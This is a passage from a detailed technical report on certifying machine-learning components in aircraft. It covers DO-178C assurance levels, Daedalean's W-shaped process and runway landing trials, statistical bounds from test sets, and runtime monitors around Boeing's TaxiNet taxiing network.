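Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the test evidence only in these general terms. They don't give an error rate, a pass mark or the size of the test set, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the agreed method is. They do list six characteristics of a trained model that the FAA has discussed with industry, including the expected error, the statistical confidence in the output, and whether the data cover every valid input. Another is sensitivity, or how much the output changes when an input changes. For a cruise-level network, a sensitivity test might check that a slightly heavier aircraft doesn't get a very different altitude. The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for these characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them.

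The RCL network is convenient to test this way because it replaces an existing calculation. Engineers could presumably run the original algorithm on as many flights as they like and compare its results with the network's.

An Issue Paper settles what an applicant must show, but the applicant must still show it for a particular piece of equipment. In December 2021, the aviation company Daedalean applied for approval of a camera system that detects other aircraft. The FAA issued an Issue Paper four months later, and Daedalean's roadmap still listed certification as a future step. Ford said that Collins had "proved it could be done", and Bezzecchi and colleagues treat RCL as a demonstration that learned algorithms can be certified. Neither account names approved equipment that contains the network, so the agreement falls short of evidence accepted in an approval.

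Other suppliers' products are harder to classify. According to AVweb's *Universal Avionics Receives TSO Approval For Aperture*, the FAA has authorised a camera system whose features include machine learning for obstacle detection and taxi guidance. But a TSO authorisation shows that equipment meets the minimum standard for its type, which doesn't by itself mean the FAA assessed a neural network. In *ML meets aerospace* (2024), Luettig, Akhiat and Daw wrote that commercial aircraft had no AI components, even in their entertainment systems.

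### Why a network can meet the rules at DAL D

For DAL D software, DO-178C doesn't require most of the objectives that a neural network can't meet. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) showed this by working through the standard in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*.

The standard divides software requirements into high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, and low-level requirements, which describe the design in enough detail for a programmer to write the code. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network as the low-level requirements, because its weights and operations are nearly all a programmer needs. They write the high-level requirements as ordinary text.

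The network can't meet the objectives for tracing low-level requirements, because engineers can't trace its weights, and the objectives that call for human review are also hard to meet. Neither set applies at DAL D. There, the developer mainly has to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements for normal and abnormal inputs, which testers can do without looking inside the network. Ford described Collins's approach similarly, saying the company verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however engineers implement it.

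This argument depends on how the developers classify the weights. The weights could also count as parameter data, like a configuration file that changes what a program does without changing its code. Even at DAL D, developers must verify that such a file is correct and complete, which means checking all the behaviour its contents produce. Dmitriev and colleagues accept that this is impossible for a large network, so they do not use parameter files for the weights. They have a reasonable precedent, since a supplement to DO-178C lets a design model serve as low-level requirements, but a regulator could still disagree.

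### The runway-sign classifier at DAL D

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel also tried the approach on a camera network. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* describes a hypothetical system that finds the signs beside runways and taxiways. The network takes an image of 128 by 128 pixels, draws a box around each sign and labels the sign as a red mandatory sign or a yellow information sign. Ordinary text-recognition software then reads the words. In the DAL D version, the system reads the sign aloud to a pilot who can also see it through the window.

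The team required the network to detect 95 per cent of signs, a figure they chose arbitrarily. They produced 500 labelled images with a flight simulator, kept 30 per cent of them for testing, and added about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network scored above 99 per cent on the combined test images.

That score is weak evidence that the network meets the 95 per cent requirement. If each of the 50 real images showed one sign, a network that finds only 95 per cent of signs would have about an 8 per cent chance of finding all 50. The simulated test also stopped being independent of the training, because when the network did badly on it, the team studied the failures, corrected the data, retrained the network and tested it again until it passed. Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge that they used the real images to demonstrate the concept, not to test the system exhaustively.

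They analysed 11 development and verification objectives and concluded that a DAL D system can meet all the necessary ones. They left out three as ordinary engineering, including loading the program onto the aircraft's computer and checking that it works there. They counted two others as met automatically because the same document served as both the system requirements and the software requirements. For the remaining six, they relied on written requirements, peer review and tests on a PC.

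No authority approved the classifier, because the study was independent of any aircraft project. In the summary of a talk about the work, Schumann noted that learned components still had no recognised means of compliance, even at low criticality.

### Structural coverage and neuron coverage

From DAL C upwards, developers also have to measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise. Suppose a conventional program says "if the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign, sound the alarm". If no test sets off the alarm, the coverage tool shows that the alarm statement never ran. Either a test is missing or the code does something the requirements don't call for. At DAL C, tests must run every statement at least once.

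A neural network's response to a holding-position sign depends on its weights rather than on code written for such signs. A coverage tool treats the weights as data, and almost any image makes the network run the same statements. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input reached 100 per cent code coverage. This met the coverage target but gave no evidence of how the network would behave on other inputs. Cofer (2023) adds that structural coverage of a network can't expose missing requirements or insufficient data.

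Researchers proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test:

neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test / all neurons

This is harder to satisfy with a single image, but full coverage can still miss an obvious fault. Take the two-neuron network used earlier to explain verifiers:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

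Suppose y must never exceed 1 when x lies between −3 and 3. A test at x = 0.5 activates the first neuron and a test at x = −0.5 activates the second. Both tests pass with y = 0.5, and neuron coverage is 100 per cent, but the network still breaks the limit at x = 3, where y = 3.

A variant called boundary coverage checks whether the tests push neurons to or beyond the edge of their usual range. That could lead a tester to try x = 3 in this example. With a camera network, though, the tester would still need to know the right answer for the new image and whether a camera could produce that image.

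In their DAL D study, Dmitriev and colleagues listed both measures as candidates for higher levels, but wrote that the measures needed further analysis first. Only an experiment can show whether tests with higher neuron coverage find more faults, and the classifier studies did not include one. By the time the team reached DAL C, they had concluded that no relevant coverage metric existed for their networks, so they changed the system's design.

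### Two networks and a monitor at DAL C

In the DAL C version, the classifier would warn the crew or apply the brakes if the aircraft was about to cross a holding-position sign without clearance. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, added a second network and a safety monitor. A different person built the second network, using a different architecture, different training software and images from another flight simulator. The monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both networks output the same type of sign and their bounding boxes overlap enough. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. The team argued that each network needs only DAL D evidence, since a mistake by one network should not get through on its own.

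The monitor measures the overlap as follows:

overlap score = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

The team set the minimum score at 0.32, which two boxes of equal size can reach even if slightly less than half of each lies inside the other. They chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time, not to meet a safety target. They don't report how often both networks make the same mistake, although the safety argument depends on that number. The two networks share a camera, so glare or a dirty lens could mislead both. Both also learned from simulated images, and the images used for each may lack the same features of real airports.

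Requiring the two networks to agree also works better against wrong answers than against missed signs, which are the more dangerous mistake for a system that is supposed to stop an aircraft from entering a runway. If each network independently finds 99 per cent of signs, both find the same sign only about 98 per cent of the time. The monitor can flag a problem when just one network finds a sign, but not when both miss it, because then they don't disagree.

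The team analysed 23 objectives that become relevant at DAL C, leaving out those for source code.

| How the study dealt with the objective | Number | What these objectives concern |
|---|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 | Mostly reviews of requirements and tests of the networks against them |
| Covered by testing the model instead of the final program | 4 | Whether the final program complies with the design and is robust, and whether its tests are correct |
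| Justified by the two networks and monitor | 4 | Derived requirements, traceability, test coverage of the design, and statement coverage |
| Left out as conventional work | 1 | Data and control links between software components |

Dmitriev and colleagues count five objectives in the architecture group, including the last one, but in their own analysis they give architecture as the reason for only four. Those four are the traceability and coverage objectives that they had earlier identified as the main obstacles. A second network may stop a hidden error from causing harm, but it does not show that the tests would have found the error.

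An authority might not accept the reduction to DAL D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower assurance level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. The team has a better argument, because using redundancy to lower the level of individual parts is established practice in aviation, but it holds only if the networks fail independently.

The study's data-tracing tool is easier to defend. The team wrote requirements for the airports, weather, time of day and viewing distance in the images, then tagged each image with the conditions it met. A reviewer of one dataset could see that 48 of its 552 images showed snow and 72 showed afternoon light. Unlike neuron coverage, these counts reveal gaps in terms an airport engineer can understand, though they don't prove that 48 snow images are enough.

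### What low-criticality results show about higher levels

The details mostly support the objection that these projects succeeded by avoiding the hard objectives. Those objectives don't apply at DAL D, and the DAL C design reaches its level by combining two DAL D networks. The researchers also planned a version that would let an aircraft taxi by itself, which would be DAL B or A, but left it for future work.

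Work on DAL D can also become quite permissive. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes marking each development activity and combining the marks into a weighted score out of 100, so good paperwork could make up for poor test results. That might be tolerable at DAL D, but it would be alarming in a flight-control system.

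The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* recommends starting with lower-risk uses and adapting the assurance methods as experience grows. A passage quoted in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* explains that experimental aircraft and small drones can provide this experience without the assurance that scheduled passenger flights would need. The FAA therefore expects applicants and regulators to learn from the easier cases how to assess the harder ones, but it does not claim that evidence from DAL D would be sufficient at DAL A.

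This argument is persuasive for some of the work. Applicants at any level will have to define an ODD, document their training data and test the network that actually flies, and RCL gave Collins and the FAA practice in assessing all three. But applicants could get any number of DAL D approvals without solving the traceability and coverage problems. The FAA's experience with RCL should also be more useful for other networks that replace a known calculation, such as those for ACAS X, than for networks that interpret camera images.

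## Detecting aircraft and runways from cameras: training data and generalisation

Daedalean, a Zurich company, makes camera systems that find runways and other aircraft. Nobody can define a runway in pixel values, so the evidence for such a system has to come from its data. An assessor needs to know which images the developers used for training, which for testing, and how far the results carry over to future flights.

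EASA began working on these questions with Daedalean in July 2019. Their two joint projects were called CoDANN (Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks). The first ended in March 2020 and used a visual landing system as its example. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a detector of other aircraft. EASA (2021) announced that the first project had shown neural networks to be feasible in safety-critical applications, a strong claim for a study that, by EASA's own account, relied on certain assumptions and a specific use case. Daedalean also had an obvious interest in the answer, and seven of the 13 people who wrote the second report were on its staff. In the public version of that report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn readers not to treat it as binding advice or as a sign that any approval will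 follow.

The main product of the two projects was the W-shaped process. Aircraft developers usually draw their work as a V, with requirements becoming more detailed down the left side and tests going up the right. The W adds a second V for data and training.

### The W-shaped process on a landing system

Daedalean and the FAA ran the first practical trial of the process between September 2020 and September 2021, on a landing aid for small private aircraft. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system and the results. A camera takes six 12-megapixel images a second. One network finds the runway, and another uses a crop of 128 by 128 pixels to estimate six numbers that describe the runway's outline, including the position of the vanishing point, where the runway's two long edges would meet if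 extended. Conventional software looks up the runway's width in a database, calculates the aircraft's position and smooths the result over time. The aid covers the approach from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway, in daylight with at least 4 km of visibility.

The developers started with data requirements. They turned the operational design domain (ODD) into ranges, such as an approach angle between 2.5 and 8 degrees, and listed the conditions that had to vary across the images, including season, cloud, sun position and terrain. The sample requirements that Balduzzi and colleagues published do not state how large an error is acceptable. Under the W-shaped process, developers set those limits later, when they choose the performance metrics.

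Daedalean collected images at 14 airports in Europe and the United States. Annotators marked the runway by hand in more than 200,000 of them, which took about 20 seconds per image and 1,100 hours in total. The company kept the annotators apart from the developers, who inspected a random sample of each batch and could accept or reject the batch but not correct it. It also stored every recording, set of labels and trained model permanently, with a digital fingerprint and a record of the files it came from, so an assessor could trace a model back to the flights its data came from. A simulator supplied another 30,000 images, and random crops, rotations and brightness changes expanded the training material to about 100 million samples.

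Balduzzi and colleagues looked for gaps in their data by dividing the aircraft's possible positions into 1,000 boxes, and found images for about 700 of them. Many of the empty boxes represented approaches that would be dangerous to fly, such as steep ones far to one side of the runway. The collection also had too few images of bad weather, desert terrain and runways wider than 50 metres. The team accepts that the data were incomplete. Filling every box would not have made the data representative, because conditions must also appear about as often as they do in service, and the team did not estimate those frequencies.

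Before training, developers set the metrics, their target values and the candidate network designs. They then train the network and check the result on a separate validation set. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this process with four attempts at the runway-finding network. The first did well on the training images but got steadily worse on the validation set, a sign of overfitting. A simpler network trained on more varied images did poorly on both. After two more rounds of changes to the learning rate and the images, the results on the two sets nearly matched.

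After repeated tuning, the validation set no longer provides independent evidence, as happened with the runway-sign classifier's simulated test images. Verifying the trained model therefore requires a test set that was not used during development, ideally one built by a different team. The project had no such set and used the validation images instead. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that the system was still in its design phase and that a suitable test set would have taken too much time and money. The missing test set is the study's most serious omission, because the strongest mathematical guarantees depend on one.

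Engineers then convert the network to another format to run on the aircraft's computers, and may store its weights with fewer digits. The network that flies can therefore differ from the one they tested, so they have to measure its accuracy again on the target hardware, along with its speed and memory use. Evidence from the deployed network also reduces the need to prove that the training software had no bugs. In the trial, however, the networks ran on an ordinary graphics processor, not on hardware built for certification. Finally, an independent reviewer confirms that the data met the requirements and that no test images were used in development.

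### What a held-out test set can prove

Suppose that a detector receives images drawn at random from some mix of conditions. Its true error rate E is the share of all such images that it would get wrong. The developers can't observe E, but they can measure an error rate Ê on n test images. If those images are independent draws from the same mix, and the developers finished the network before testing it, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two rates are likely to be:

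P(|Ê − E| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95 per cent confidence, and solving for ε gives the margin:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) = √(3.69 / 2n)

For 10,000 images, the margin is √0.000184 = 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. So if a detector misses the runway in 1 per cent of the test images, its true miss rate is unlikely to exceed 2.4 per cent. The calculation is attractive for neural networks because it requires no knowledge of what happens inside them.

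Dividing the margin by ten takes a hundred times as many images. A better formula exists for very rare errors. If a detector makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so 10,000 independent images with no mistakes would put the limit at about 3 in 10,000.

If the developers use the same images to choose among k finished networks, the bound still holds once 2k replaces the 2 inside the logarithm. With 100 candidates and 10,000 images, the margin rises only from 1.4 to 2.0 points.

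It would be more convenient to get a guarantee from the training images and skip the test set. Balduzzi and colleagues give the general form of such a statement:

P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ

Here E_in is the error on the training images, E_out is the error on unseen images, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The margin ε shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, but the amount of data needed can be impractically large. Because training uses the images to select the network, a worst-case bound has to hold for every network that training could have produced. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. With that number as k, 200,000 training images give a margin of about 745 percentage points, which is uninformative because error rates cannot exceed 100 per cent. Reducing the margin to 1.4 points would take about 60 billion independent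 images.

Networks usually do far better than the bound, because training doesn't pick the worst possible network. Taking the training method or the particular network into account can tighten the bound. But a held-out test set needs much less theory, and an assessor can check the arithmetic on one page.

### Video frames and changed conditions

Consecutive video frames show the same runway in the same light, so they are not independent samples. To prepare for flight tests in Florida, Daedalean flew about 40 approaches of roughly 90 seconds each and obtained about 20,000 images for development. If the company had kept these images as a test set, counting them as 20,000 independent samples would have given a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. It is more reasonable to count the 40 approaches as independent samples, which gives a margin of 21 points. Even this is optimistic, because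 25 of the approaches were to the same runway.

Choosing validation images at random hides poor generalisation. One of Daedalean's validation sets consisted of random frames from the recordings used for training, some taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image, so Balduzzi and colleagues expected the network to do about as well on it as on the training set. They also held back whole approaches to runways used in training and, as the hardest check, every image of certain other runways.

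The other assumption is that the test images come from the same mix of conditions as the images in service. If condition c makes up a share p_c of the images and the detector's error rate in that condition is e_c, the overall error rate is:

E = Σ p_c e_c

Suppose a detector misses the runway in 1 per cent of images in ordinary light and in 20 per cent when the sun is low and straight ahead. If 2 per cent of the test images have low sun, the measured miss rate is about 1.4 per cent. On a winter route where 25 per cent of images have low sun, the miss rate would be about 5.8 per cent. A larger test set with the original mix would only make the 1.4 per cent estimate more precise.

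Balduzzi and colleagues' results show how much a new runway affects the network's errors. The table gives errors in the vertical position of the vanishing point, measured partway through training. The network also estimated its own uncertainty as a standard deviation. If those estimates were right, about 68 per cent of the errors would be within one estimated standard deviation.

| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | 95th percentile of error (pixels) | Errors within the stated uncertainty |
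|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames from the training recordings | 1.6 | 16.8 | 73% |
| Held-back approaches, Buochs (Switzerland) | 1.0 | 15.9 | 81% |
| Held-back approaches, Florida | 1.3 | 6.4 | 54% |
| Held-back approaches, Brno (Czech Republic) | 6.2 | 52.8 | 23% |
| Held-back runways | 16.8 | 292.4 | 23% |

On new runways, the median error was about ten times that for random frames, and the network was badly overconfident. Balduzzi and colleagues infer that it had memorised some aspects of the training runways. They think it generalised well to new approaches on familiar runways, but at Brno, one of the familiar runways, the median error was almost four times that for random frames.

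The study calls the 95th percentile error the "worst case", but one image in 20 has a larger error. At six images a second, that is about one every three seconds. Smoothing over time can remove errors that vary from frame to frame but not a consistent error, and on the new runways the average error was not zero.

The team also blurred parts of the images to find out which parts the network relied on. Blurring the runway usually worsened the position estimate much more than blurring the background did, which is reassuring. At Buochs, however, the estimates depended less on the runway's corners and more on its surroundings as the aircraft got closer. A network that has learned the scenery around one airfield may not perform as well at another.

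### Eighteen approaches in Florida

On 31 March 2021, the team flew 18 approaches in a Cessna 182 with FAA staff on board. The detailed record is more mixed than the summary in AVweb (2022), which described robust performance on trained and untrained runways in challenging conditions.

On the first flight, the system failed to lock on in two of four approaches to a runway it had not been trained on, because a parallel runway came into view first. Its uncertainty was so high that it gave no guidance, which is the safe way to fail. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. On the second flight, it performed well on all the approaches to another runway it had not been trained on, some of them in severe glare, although a wrong runway width in the database made it underestimate distance and height. In the evening, it did not detect a runway that FAA pilots could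 see. Some of the evening flying took place in light too dim for the system's stated operating limits.

Eighteen approaches are too few to establish a low failure rate, because a true rate of 15 per cent per approach would still be plausible even if all 18 had gone perfectly. The team had also switched off the unfinished check for out-of-distribution images. Researchers have tested this kind of monitor more thoroughly on taxiing aircraft.

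The required evidence depends on whether the guidance advises a pilot or controls an autopilot. Balduzzi and colleagues assign the guidance function DAL C if it only advises a pilot, but DAL A if it controls an autopilot, because undetected wrong guidance could then make the autopilot fly the aircraft into the ground.

### From missed images to failures per flight hour

Aviation sets its safety limits per flight hour, but developers test networks image by image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the conversion from one to the other for a camera system that warns a taxiing crew about No Entry signs. Losing the warning is a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The system's safety analysis allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs the learned component misses. An aircraft passes two No Entry signs on an average flight, so Pai halves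 the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴, in effect the allowed chance of missing any one sign.

The system decides from a set of 12 images, a certain number of which must show the sign. At 30 knots, the highest taxiing speed in the example, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and about 20 metres more while braking to a stop. If the system starts looking for the sign from 85 metres away, that leaves only about 19 metres, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds, so the images are taken very close together.

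To see what this means for the network, suppose that the system needs at least six detections out of 12, a number chosen here for illustration. It then misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more images. If p is the chance of failure on each image and the failures are independent, the chance of missing the sign is:

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, j) pʲ (1 − p)¹²⁻ʲ, for j = 7 to 12

This stays within 2 × 10⁻⁴ as long as p is no more than about 12 per cent, which a modern detector can easily achieve. But if the network always fails on either all 12 images or none, p can be no more than 0.02 per cent, about 600 times lower. Real footage lies between these extremes, probably nearer the second, because the 12 images span only 1.2 seconds and a sign that is faded in one is faded in all of them.

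A fixed network adds no randomness of its own. As Pai explains, it always gives the same response to the same input, so its failure rate depends on how often the inputs that it gets wrong turn up:

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) P(x)

The term 1_f(x) equals 1 if the network gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and P(x) is how often that input occurs in service. The safety calculation therefore depends on representative data. Testers should also count encounters with signs instead of images. Even for a failure classed as minor in aviation, showing a miss rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95 per cent confidence would take about 15,000 independent encounters without a miss.

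Researchers are still working out how to argue that a DAL A system is safe. In a study for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) consider a hypothetical system that uses three cameras to steer an aircraft to the runway's centreline after touchdown. Their argument has to show that the developers specified the right behaviour, that the system behaves as specified, and that anything else it does is harmless. Paul and colleagues find the approach promising but say it needs further work.

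### What EASA took up, and where PilotEye stands

The W-shaped process has made more progress with regulators than the landing system has. EASA built it into its machine-learning guidance, and Avionics News (2023) reported that the guidance issued in December 2021 requires applicants to comply with the process. However, guidance is weaker than a rule, and EASA's rulemaking is separate.

The process requires developers to show that their data are representative and that their model generalises, but it doesn't specify how. To find concrete means of compliance, EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval). A consortium of Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis studied whether data are representative, what can guarantee generalisation, and how robust models and learning algorithms are. *Artificial Intelligence*,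 EASA's 2024 announcement of the final report, says that the consortium identified and assessed some methods and tools on complex aviation examples and proposed a generic development pipeline for putting the W-shaped process into practice. EASA used the early findings in its guidance and planned to use the rest in rulemaking. The announcement, which came four years after the original CoDANN report, does not name a method that EASA accepts for any of the three subjects.

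PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the American avionics maker Avidyne, alerts pilots to traffic that other equipment may miss, such as a glider without a transmitter. In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, says the company trains its algorithm on one dataset, verifies it on a separate one and then locks it so that it can't change in flight. If so, PilotEye has the independent data that the landing study lacked. Gouverneur gave no size, error rate or breakdown by region for the verification dataset, so his statement describes a sound procedure but doesn't show how well the detector performed.

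He also said that EASA and the FAA had provided guidance on certifying such systems, and that Daedalean was aiming for certification by the end of 2025. The company had repeatedly pushed back its target dates since applying in December 2021. In August 2025, Destinus, a Dutch maker of unmanned aircraft for civil and military customers, announced that it would buy Daedalean.

The most detailed account of PilotEye's progress is *Daedalean PilotEye*, published in October 2025 in the magazine of AOPA, the American aircraft owners' association. PilotEye had passed two of the four certification audits, and the third was due to start that summer. The first two audits usually cover plans and development, while the third examines the verification results. The regulators had therefore accepted Daedalean's way of working before they finished judging the evidence it produced. AOPA reported that nobody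 had yet certified a safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation.

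## Aircraft taxiing by camera: monitors and backup controllers

Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental neural network, to help an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway or runway. It became a test case in Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Many researchers who studied TaxiNet assumed it would sometimes be wrong and looked for ways to stop its mistakes from taking the aircraft off the pavement.

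A camera on the right wing photographs the ground ahead. TaxiNet, a neural network, uses each image to estimate the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A conventional controller uses both estimates to steer. The steering affects the next image, so a bad estimate can move the aircraft to a place where the network's estimates are even worse.

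### How TaxiNet fails on its own

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet without a monitor in the X-Plane flight simulator. Boeing had not told the testers at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they could not target conditions missing from the training data. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position, and let TaxiNet steer for 30 seconds. The aircraft started up to 8 metres off the centreline and had to get within 1.5 metres of it in 10 seconds, then stay there. It did so in only 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 runs, and in 9.1 per cent it left the runway.

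TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off where a crossing runway hid the painted lines. Its performance also fluctuated on clear afternoons, even though the images were bright and sharp. The testers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture after noon, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. They also reran the failures with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimates, and the controller met the requirement every time, so all these failures came from the network.

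Retraining helped, and the best new version met the requirement in 86 per cent of runs and left the runway in 0.5 per cent. But extra training on images of the intersection lowered another version's success rate from 82 to 73 per cent. Fremont and colleagues consider a 14 per cent failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and describe TaxiNet as a simple prototype that nobody meant to deploy. Its failure rates are little evidence of what a finished product could achieve, but its frequent failures make it useful for testing a monitor.

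### The Simplex pattern

The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed an arrangement called Simplex for controllers that nobody can fully verify. The unverified controller runs the system most of the time because it performs better. A monitor watches the state of the system and switches to a simpler controller, which engineers can verify, when the system gets too close to danger. The switch has to happen while the simpler controller can still recover, which for a taxiing aircraft means before a wheel leaves the pavement.

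Suppose an aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second (about 19 knots) and bad estimates have turned it 10 degrees away from the centreline. It must stay within 8 metres of the line, the limit that Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, set for TaxiNet. The backup controller brakes in a straight line at 2 m/s², and one second passes before the brakes take hold. With speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a, the aircraft needs this distance to stop:

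vt + v²/2a = 10 × 1 + 10²/(2 × 2) = 35 metres

At 10 degrees, those 35 metres carry it 35 × sin 10° = 6.1 metres sideways. The monitor therefore has to order the stop before the aircraft is 1.9 metres from the centreline. More generally, the backup can still recover as long as:

d ≥ (vt + v²/2a) sin θ + e

Here d is the sideways distance left before the limit, θ is the heading error, and e is the largest error in the monitor's own measurement of position. If that measurement can be wrong by 1 metre, the monitor has to act at 0.9 metres from the centreline, so it would stop the aircraft for small deviations that TaxiNet might have corrected. At a slower speed of 5 metres per second, with the same measurement error, the monitor can wait until the aircraft is 5 metres from the centreline.

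### The guard around Boeing's taxiing network

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a guard of this kind that Collins Aerospace built. DO-178C requires confidence that software has no unintended functions, and tracing can't provide that confidence for a neural network. Collins instead tried to ensure that unintended behaviour inside the network could not endanger the aircraft.

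The guard can draw on four monitors:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity to follow its distance from the centreline. Collins preferred this estimate whenever it was available and accurate enough.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection.
- The inertial monitor calculates position from measured acceleration when the other two estimates are unavailable.
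- The confidence monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, and can let the aircraft resume after a temporary intervention.

A selector uses the position monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. As in the worked example, slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. This helps avoid needless stops, which are themselves a problem on a runway. Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the code was correct.

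The team tested the guard with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One learned only from morning images and then had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The guard intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both demonstrations. The work used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. Cofer does not report how often the guard failed to intervene or stopped the aircraft needlessly, so the demonstrations show that the design can work but not how reliably.

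The three monitors are also only partly independent. The vision monitor looks for the same painted line as the network and would probably lose it at the runway intersection too. Its estimate also resets the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from whichever of the two estimates is better. A wrong position estimate from the camera could therefore affect all three. The inertial monitor can't replace the others for long, because a constant acceleration error of 0.02 m/s² grows to a position error of 1 metre after 10 seconds and 9 metres after 30.

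### A guard inside the network

The Collins position monitors measure where the aircraft is. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead looked inside TaxiNet for signs that an estimate was unreliable. They extracted rules linking patterns of neuron values to errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. When an image produces one of these patterns, a guard rejects it and the system takes another image. After a set number of rejections in a row, the system enters a safe state.

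The test used 11,108 images from Boeing, with the aircraft's position across the taxiway divided into five bands and its heading into three. The guard accepted 82.1 per cent of the images. TaxiNet chose the right position band for 62.4 per cent of all images and 65.8 per cent of the accepted ones. For heading, the figures were 70 and 76 per cent.

These gains are modest, and the guard did little to reduce the errors that matter most. In 303 images, the aircraft was in one of the two outermost bands but the network placed it in the central one, which could lead the controller to keep going straight near the edge. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues' published counts, the guard let 223 of these images through.

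The team then estimated how these errors would affect the moving aircraft. For each true position, they counted how often the network reported each possible position, and used the shares as probabilities:

P(estimate j | true state i) = images of state i that the network labels j / all images of state i

For example, of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was heading straight, the network classified 4,748 (67.5 per cent) correctly. A probabilistic model checker combined these figures with simple models of the controller and the aircraft to calculate the chance of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps. The calculation took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, because it isn't affected by the size of the network. The guard lowered the chance of leaving the taxiway. Another tool, which put confidence intervals around the result, could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

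The calculation assumes that the test images represent operating conditions and that those conditions don't change. It also treats repeated camera readings as independent, so with a rejection rate of 17.9 per cent, the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 1 in 30 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues take this low probability of an abort as a sign that the fail-safe mechanism works well, but on a real taxiway, low sun that spoils one image will usually spoil the next nine. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) is more pessimistic. It starts from the worst case, in which TaxiNet's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong, and derives conditions that the network must meet for the whole system to be safe, without using error frequencies.

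### Detecting unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detectors check the input image instead of the estimate. Some measure the distance from a new image to the nearest training image. Others fit a probability distribution to the training images and raise an alarm when a new image is too improbable. Comparing raw pixels works badly, so most detectors compare the internal features that a neural network computes from each image.

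*Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) explains why those features can fail. A network learns the features it needs for its training task, and these may not separate new things from familiar ones. In a 2022 experiment, Dietterich and a colleague trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 photograph classes and then showed it the other four. Many of the new images fell among the clusters of known ones, where a distance check would accept them. Dietterich says that newer vision models, trained on far more varied images, have brought major improvements, but that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty.

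His experiment concerned new kinds of object, whereas TaxiNet had trouble at dawn because the light on a familiar runway was different. Detecting that kind of change is no easier, because the detector has to ignore harmless changes, such as fresh paint, and still react to a shadow that confuses the network. The network can also estimate well from an unfamiliar image and badly from a familiar one, so even a perfect novelty detector would miss some errors and flag some good estimates.

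### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a single estimate with a range that has a stated chance of containing the true value. The developers set aside n calibration images with known positions, which the network has not seen in training, and record the size of the network's error on each. They choose an acceptable failure rate α, sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. That error, q, sets the width of the range. The guarantee for a new image with true position Y and estimate Ŷ is:

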